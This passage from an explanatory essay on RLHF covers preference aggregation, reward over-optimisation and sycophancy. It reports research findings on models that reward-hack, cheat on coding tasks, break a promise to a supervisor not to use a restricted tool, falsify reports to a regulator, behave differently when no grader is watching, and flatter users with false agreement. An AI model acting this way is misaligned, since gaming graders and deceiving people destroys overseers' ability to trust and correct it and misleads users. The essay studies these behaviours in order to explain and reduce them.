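The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens. In one example, $s=5$ and one-fifth of the population values a certain answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other four-fifths value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from an even split. Because the majority is four times as large, every pair of answers comes out at almost exactly 50:50. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish the special answer from the others, although it is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others is worth 0.08.

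With a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, RLHF can do far worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. In the paper's example, nearly all comparisons involve an answer C that the reference model hardly ever gives. The policy can't move far enough to give C often, so in practice the choice is between A and B, and the information about them comes mainly from their comparisons with C. Because a few people love B, it beats C slightly more often than A does, and the policy gives B almost every time, although A is worth much more on average.

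These are worst cases. The exponential result requires a large mismatch between the answers that raters compared and those the reference model writes. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from models close to its reference model, and Gölz and colleagues do not establish how RLHF performs when the two match. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured the loss on real people's ratings, but only of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from these ratings and applied Nash learning. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, so the best single mix of coffees for that group would have been worth 28% more to its members.

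### Raters who vote tactically

Under the Borda count, voters can gain by lying. When the comparisons include a weaker copy of B, B beats A by 72.5% to 55%. If A's supporters all claim to prefer the copy to B, B's count falls to 45%, the copy gets 50%, and A wins with 55%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) finds that raters can manipulate two published methods for combining diverse preferences. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the policy almost worthless by feigning a strong preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

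A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any such method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy. Their proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. As a compromise, they estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median on each feature. A rater who is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. This makes lying nearly pointless if there is enough data on each rater, but the proof of this result also assumes that the policy can adjust every feature independently.

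Payments could also encourage honest ratings, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers such schemes. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider them often impractical.

None of this work shows that paid raters vote tactically. Many don't know whose model they are training, and a contractor whose choices look odd may lose the job. People with a stake in the outcome would have more reason to do so, so the risk grows as developers invite the public to take part.

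### Asking more people

The most direct response to these problems is to collect ratings from a better sample of people. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains ratings from people in many countries and records which person gave each one. Community Alignment, a newer public dataset, also contains comparisons from people in several countries. Researchers can use such data to see who disagrees with whom, which they can't do with anonymous labels.

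A better sample corrects errors about how common each view is. In the college example, the company's customers were richer than applicants in general, so a representative panel would include more low-income students. The score would still favour the other students' preference unless low-income students were a majority. Even if the 55:45 split above exactly matched the division of a whole country, the fitted score would still favour A.

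PRISM's 100-point ratings contain some information about how strongly people feel. But the same person's ratings can be inconsistent, and one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have to establish whether responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. Otherwise a developer may mistake noise for moral disagreement and try to balance the two sides.

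### Changing the rule

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, offers many other rules. Here is what some of them do with the two answers, assuming that people always choose the one they value more:

| Rule | Share of A | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score, β = 0.1 | 88% | 0.60 |
| Nash learning, no KL penalty | 100% | 0.55 |
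| Follow one randomly chosen person | 55% | 0.73 |
| Maximise average value | 0% | 0.945 |

Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee in Gölz and colleagues' model but comes last here, because it uses only the fact that A has a majority. Following the preference of a randomly chosen person does better. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method is also strategyproof, since nobody who might be chosen gains by naming an answer they don't want. Maximising average value requires information that the comparisons don't contain.

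Wojtowicz and colleagues also work out how to maximise average value while capping the harm to any person or group. Giving B harms each member of the majority by 0.1, and giving A harms each member of the minority by 1, so a cap of 0.5 would rule out always giving A. They apply such rules to people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' answers. Their method assumes that each person's values are a weighted sum of known features and that the developer has already learned the weights.

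An explicit rule for settling moral disagreements lets people see the rule and argue about it. The Borda count also settles these disagreements, but inside a loss function, where few people would look for it. The choice of rule is still a moral choice. Someone who thinks a majority should decide will want a different row of the table from someone who thinks nobody should bear a heavy loss, and no theorem about distortion can show which rule to choose.

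### Writing the principles down

Developers can also ask the public for principles instead of ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2024 paper by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes aligning a language model this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something similar, a standard that the people affected have negotiated.

People can read the reason for a principle and object to it before training starts, and nobody has to judge thousands of answers. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a list of principles is also the result of combining many people's views, so the problem of how to combine them remains. Someone also has to decide what to do when two principles conflict. OpenAI asked its raters to look for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which few people would reject, but its instructions about which of the three should give way still needed exceptions.

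People who disagree about assisted dying can all accept the principle "respect human dignity". Their agreement on the wording may hide the disagreement until a user asks about a dying parent, and whoever interprets the principle for that case decides between their views. Public input seems most useful when people disagree because nobody has asked them to weigh the other side's reasons, and less useful when they have weighed those reasons and still disagree.

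### Different answers for different people

In the two-answer example, an assistant that knew which group a user belonged to could give everyone their favourite answer and reach an average value of 1, which no single policy can do. Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups.

Brodkey and colleagues developed a method for overlapping groups, since one user may be young, religious and a nurse. It learns one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account, and guarantees every group the distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. In the coffee test, it cut the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. If group membership doesn't predict preferences, the guarantee is no better than before.

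Other methods described by Halpern and colleagues give each user a personal reward. To work with only a few ratings per person, they model each user's taste as a blend of a few shared components. The survey also mentions the objection that a personalized assistant may narrow what users read and reinforce what they already believe. A developer can instead train several reward models for different outlooks and give the user more than one answer. On a contested moral question, this at least shows the user that people disagree, which a single high-scoring answer may not.

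Personalisation works well for differences of taste, because giving one user longer answers doesn't affect other users. But many moral disagreements are about what people may do to others. If two users disagree about whether it is acceptable to read a partner's private messages, a personalised assistant could help one of them do it and advise the other against it. Both users would rate their answers highly, but the ratings would not include the partner's view.

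## What happens when the score becomes the target

Training pushes the assistant towards answers with high scores, whether a score stands for one user or a whole country. The fifth premise is that people would also prefer those answers. This premise can be false even if the reward model is right about nearly all the answers that raters compared, because training changes which answers the assistant gives.

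In RLHF, over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where true quality stops rising and begins to fall. It is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control, and the popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised assistant still gets high scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what users want.

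### A rare answer with a high score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers to a prompt. Before training, the model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The answers' true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which the third answer has in full and the others lack. The scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

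This reward model would still look good in an ordinary test. If we draw pairs of different answers from the untrained model, it ranks 92% of them correctly, since the third answer seldom comes up. Here is what the exact solution does as β gets smaller:

| β | Share of the third answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
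| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Quality initially improves because the first answer replaces the second, then drops as the third takes over. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the model was steadily improving.

Real reward models have picked up features like this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to score answers containing apologies highly. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training gives those tokens a higher score. Raters would presumably have marked such answers down, but they saw few of them in the comparisons.

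### Measuring the peak

Finding out where quality peaks would take a great many human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They generated 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better, and used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an assistant against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score, which counts as true quality in this setup.

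The team optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the assistant as it is, generates *n* answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the resulting policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The change in true quality followed these curves:

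$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers. With the illustrative values $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the first curve gives:

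| Distance $d$ | Answers to choose from | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | +0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

Quality is highest when the reward model picks the best of about 147 answers. When it picks from 24 million, the answer it chooses is no better on average than one picked at random.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls more gently than the best-of-*n* curve, returning to the starting quality at about 2.7 times the peak distance instead of twice. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula can't be right very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning covers much more distance for the same improvement, so equal values of $d$ don't mean equal amounts of optimisation. When the team compared the methods at equal scores from the small model, they looked more alike, and reinforcement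 learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The best-of-*n* curve is worth taking seriously partly because the researchers chose its formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models worked better. For reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed almost constant as the reward model grew while $b$ shrank, so quality peaked further out. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The team tried only two sizes of assistant. The one with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

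### Why quality falls

Random errors in the score can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. Half of the apparent gain is luck, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better across the range of lengths that the judge compared, the reward model would learn that longer is better, and training would then produce answers so long that this stops being true. The team had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

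A feature may also correlate with quality without causing it. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer raises its score without adding information. A model that is capable enough might manipulate the reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that its judge is right by definition. A human rater may miss an error or follow an instruction that users would disagree with, and an assistant can exploit those flaws too. The curves therefore show only the damage from imitating a judge imperfectly.

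### Later results

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the measure of true quality. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern across training methods and model sizes, and reports that with DPO-type methods it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

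Gao and colleagues had found no tidy law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat training as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, using imperfect information about which draw is best. With perfect information, the best of $n$ draws is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average. Since $\log n$ is close to the KL divergence, this explains why quality at first rises in proportion to $d$. With only $M$ comparisons to go on, they prove that the gain can't exceed

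$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ the spread of quality among answers, and $p$ the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't bring any more improvement, because the comparisons don't contain the information. The formula also implies that extra data pays off slowly. Taking $p$ as 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

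Aouad and colleagues tested how quality depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best quality reached with an amount of data $M$ closely followed the square root of $\log M$. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but the square root fitted significantly better for the larger ones. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. These experiments still used a model as the judge, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

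### Limiting how far training goes

The KL penalty is the usual protection. In the three-answer example, quality improves at β = 0.1 but collapses when the penalty is weakened to β = 0.02. But the third answer has the highest score at every β. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", since it limits the damage from a bad score without correcting the score.

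In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no better than early stopping, which means ending training before quality starts to fall. True quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. At a given distance, policies trained with the penalty could score higher on the small reward model, but their true quality was not measurably better. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, though it requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their result might depend on their settings, so the question seems open.

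Some recent large-scale training omits the penalty for departing from the reference model. The *Wasserstein* paper's examples come from training models to reason, in one case with rewards computed by fixed rules. A large departure is easier to accept with rule-based rewards than with a learned score, which becomes less reliable as the model's answers change.

Early stopping is difficult because the reward model's score keeps rising after the quality of the answers has peaked. Lambert describes a check that Bai and colleagues used in 2022. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. This check catches quirks peculiar to one reward model, but if raters in both halves favoured longer answers, both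 scores would keep rising.

### Reward models that can be unsure

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed it as a remedy, on the idea that separately trained models tend to make different mistakes about unfamiliar answers. Suppose five models give a strange answer scores of 2, 1, 9, 3 and 2. A policy trained against the third model alone would learn to produce that answer. The average score is 3.4 and the lowest is 1, so training against either would reward that answer much less.

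Ensembles of reward models have helped, but only partly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) also tried optimising the lowest score, because averaging the scores had brought only limited improvement in the earlier work. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles mitigate but don't eliminate reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through a flaw in the grading, without doing what the task was meant to require. An ensemble is least useful against a bias in the comparisons, because all its models learn the bias and their agreement then looks like confidence.

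Running several large models also takes a lot of computation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty into a single reward model. The model describes each answer by a set of features, most of them inactive for any one answer, and treats both the features and their weights as uncertain. An ordinary reward model gives a single score with no indication of how uncertain it is. The sparse features should also make it harder for length or style to affect every score. Duan and colleagues report less over-optimisation and better results on unfamiliar data. Still, no statistical method can determine from the comparisons alone whether raters chose long answers because they wanted them, so a developer has to decide which features count as bias.

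### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have raters compare the policy's current answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy, as Christiano and colleagues found they had to do in Pong. In the three-answer example, raters would soon see the third answer often enough to mark it down.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to calculate the effect of repeatedly replacing the reward model during training. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and the constants stay the same, quality gains an extra $b\,d\log k$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, dividing a distance of 20 into four rounds would raise the total gain from 5 to 12. This is a calculation, and they said that it must fail with enough rounds.

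Wolf and colleagues tried four rounds with small open models and a 7-billion-parameter judge. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the judge. Most variants stopped improving much after three rounds, and every variant still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked far better than the alternatives they tried. Restarting each round from the original policy was safe but limited how far the policy could develop. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

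When people are the judges, each round requires paying for new ratings. These correct the reward model where it mispredicted how raters would judge unfamiliar answers. They don't help where the raters themselves are mistaken, and a policy whose errors have become harder to spot will presumably get good ratings despite them in the next round too.

### Situations that nobody rated

Raters can only compare answers to the prompts they get. Chat assistants now also work as agents that write and run code or operate websites over many steps. A developer who has trained an assistant on ratings of chat replies is relying on its good behaviour carrying over to this work.

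*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that had learned to reward-hack during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit emergent misalignment. The team then gave the models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour in agentic tests remained.

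The 70% figure is the highest among several tests, and these models had learned to cheat before the safety training began. Even so, a developer who tested them only in chat would have concluded that RLHF had solved the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with "inoculation prompting", in which they told the model during training that the hack was acceptable, so that hacking no longer broke a rule. This reduced the emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

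Dubiński and colleagues found a similar split using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of helpful chat replies and code with hidden security flaws. When flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers to the same questions as code, the rate was 22.3%. The effect was much smaller when they trained the model on chat after the flawed code instead of mixing the two. After 10,000 chat examples, the rate with the code-like prompt was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it.

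In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether teaching a model good behaviour first would reduce cheating. They trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a set of written rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. The rule-trained model cheated less than the original on short text tasks with an exploitable grading rule, but about as often on one set of agentic coding tasks. The team then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded cheating. This raised the original model's cheating rate on a set of impossible programming problems from 3% to 38%, and the rule-trained models learned to cheat on such problems too. Rewarding them for following the rules during the same training did not reduce this cheating. They still cheated less than the original on the short text tasks, which were least like the new training.

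### Reward-seeking

A model can get a high score without representing the score at all, since it may simply have learned to give the kinds of answer that score well. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, represents the grader (whatever judges its output) and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. Gao and colleagues' warning about deliberate manipulation concerned models that could do something like this.

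Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that tries to do the task well behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. Asking the model or telling it about a grader isn't reliable, since a capable model may recognise the test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are swapped. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies behave differently, with each doing what it believes the grader rewards.

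The researchers applied this to snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its coding task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
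|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot mostly followed the grader's supposed preferences, in both cases against the wishes of its developer's leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a similar result in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The tendency also grew over the training run in trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The gap changed comparatively little when the invented documents gave two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, conflicting preferences. That makes it less likely that the model had just become more responsive to the documents in general.

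To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. A version that others had trained to reward-hack also followed the grader more than the unmodified model did, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

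These snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the graders mostly check code without a human rater. Most of the paper's measurements also come from coding tasks. But a reward model fitted to human ratings is also a grader, and a model could learn to aim for its score in the same way. More ratings might not fix this. If a reward-seeking model misbehaves and raters mark it down, it may learn only that this grader penalises this behaviour, and continue when nobody seems to be grading. Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) reports a model of roughly this kind, which took harmful actions for reward in simulated tests but behaved well in tests without a clear grader.

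Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting. In ordinary chat, a model might follow rough habits about what satisfies users, while the same model might reason explicitly about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning. Raters who see only its chat replies would then have no chance to notice this reasoning.

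## When people prefer to be agreed with

An assistant could give people exactly the answers they prefer and still serve them badly. The sixth premise, that an assistant should do what people prefer, implies that this can't happen. Researchers have tested the premise mostly by studying sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when the assistant should correct or disagree with them. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of sycophancy.

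### Proper agreement and sycophancy

An assistant that agrees with a user is often right to do so. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate, for instance because the user's claim is wrong and the answer lets it stand. Some examples:

| Subject | Agreement is proper | Agreement is sycophantic |
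|---|---|---|
| A fact | "You can't see the Great Wall from the Moon, can you?" | "Muscle turns into fat if you stop exercising, doesn't it?" |
| The user's work | "I think this proof is right" (it is) | "I think this proof is right" (it divides by zero) |
| A decision | "I'd rather have a small wedding" | "I'm putting my savings into one share because it can't fall" |
| A quarrel | "It hurt when my friend forgot my birthday" | "I read my friend's messages, and she has no right to be angry" |

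The two users with a proof wrote the same words, so nobody can recognise sycophancy from the wording alone. An answer can also flatter a user while contradicting them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The paper calls this social sycophancy because the answer affirms the person rather than their statement.

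Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure inappropriate agreement using a language model that first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or a personal experience that no outsider can check. The model then rates the answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counts as sycophantic if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. On 299 examples, this grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

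### Agreement in the comparisons

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) were the first to systematically link sycophancy to the comparisons that reward models learn from. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

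The developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in the ratings. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. From these features alone, a simple statistical model predicted raters' choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

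No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so these preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model also had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made two forms of sycophancy rarer. But during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

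In a further test, people compared two answers to a user who believed one of 266 misconceptions. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed with the user. The team had made the second answer persuasive by picking the best of 4,096 attempts. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

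This last test is weaker evidence against the sixth premise than it might seem. The raters didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so those who chose the sycophantic answer may have believed it. That would be a failure to recognise the better answer, which counts against the third premise instead, and better-informed raters would correct it. The sixth premise is in doubt only if people still prefer agreement when they could have found out that the answer was wrong.

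### When training amplifies agreement

Even when a preference is worth only a few percentage points, reinforcement learning can turn the small advantage in score into a large change in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out exactly when this makes an assistant agree more often with false beliefs.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, the factor by which the exact solution reweights each answer, over the reference model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, the trained policy agrees with probability $q$, where

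$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Training therefore increases sycophancy on this prompt exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here, so a large β in their paper means hard optimisation.)

Suppose the reference model agrees with the user 10% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point higher than every correcting one. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 9. At β = 1 they grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, and the policy agrees 23% of the time. At β = 0.25 the factor is $e^4$, about 55, and the policy agrees 86% of the time.

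The averages $m_1$ and $m_0$ give much more weight to high scores than an ordinary average does. Suppose instead that correcting answers all score 1, while 19 agreeing answers out of 20 score 0 and the twentieth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. The reward model now clearly favours correction on average, by 1 to 0.15:

| β | Share of agreement if all agreeing answers score 1 higher | Share of agreement if one agreeing answer in 20 scores very high |
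|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 94% |

In the second case, gentle training reduces sycophancy, but harder training on the same scores makes it almost universal. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected harder training to reduce it further. The reverse can also happen, with a few excellent corrections coming to dominate the model's responses as β falls.

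Shapira and colleagues add that amplification almost disappears when the reference model is confident of the facts and rarely agrees with the false belief. With a small enough β, however, even rare agreement can become common. If the reference model agrees in one of a thousand answers and agreement earns a reward 1 point higher, the share of answers that agree rises to 5% at β = 0.25 and to 96% at β = 0.1.

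The advantage in score has to come from the raters. If their choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might prefer agreement. They may like an answer that is supportive and lets the user save face, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's mistake, in which case they choose the agreeing answer because they think it is correct, not because it agrees.

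Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, reward models will be more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts than when they rate answers to strangers' prompts.

#### The smallest sufficient penalty

The paper also derives a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy is

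$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the first example, the penalty is 1, which exactly cancels the advantage and brings agreement back to 10%. In the second example, the penalty is 0 at β = 1, where training does no harm, and 1.25 at β = 0.25. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, so the assistant should keep as much as possible of what it gained from training. It also keeps any sycophancy it had before training.

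To apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that detects when a user holds a false belief and an answer endorses it. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief by leaving something out. Any real detector would make mistakes, and the policy could learn to exploit them, just as it exploits mistakes in a reward model. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

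#### The experiments

They tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions from Sharma's tests in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and three public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

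They then used a different model to generate several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring answer. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before.

The direction of change fits the theory well, but the 30–40% figure is less certain. The team instructed the model, through a system prompt, to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, so the sets may also differ in warmth, length or confidence, which the team did not control for. Some prompts are also odd. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue, which is not really a false belief. Even at face value, the result means these reward models scored correction higher on most prompts.

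### How strongly raters favour agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader to three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, people from five countries compared four answers at a time. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one:

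| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the gap comes from cases where the user was right. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. The gap was inconsistent in cases that called for correction. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreeable answers was also stronger when users had signalled that they didn't want disagreement.

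Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple story that raters like flattery and so teach it to models. They suspect that part of the difference comes from how each project asked for judgements. Someone voting on a website may pick the answer they enjoy, while someone in a study of values may think about which answer is better. If so, a developer can reduce sycophancy without giving up human ratings, by changing who rates the answers and what they are asked.

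The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues prove what follows if agreement scores higher, and nothing in the Meta data contradicts that. Both find that the tendency to favor agreement varies a great deal between prompts. They differ on how common the problem is. On that question, the Meta study has better evidence about raters because it examined people's actual choices between answers that nobody had written to be sycophantic.

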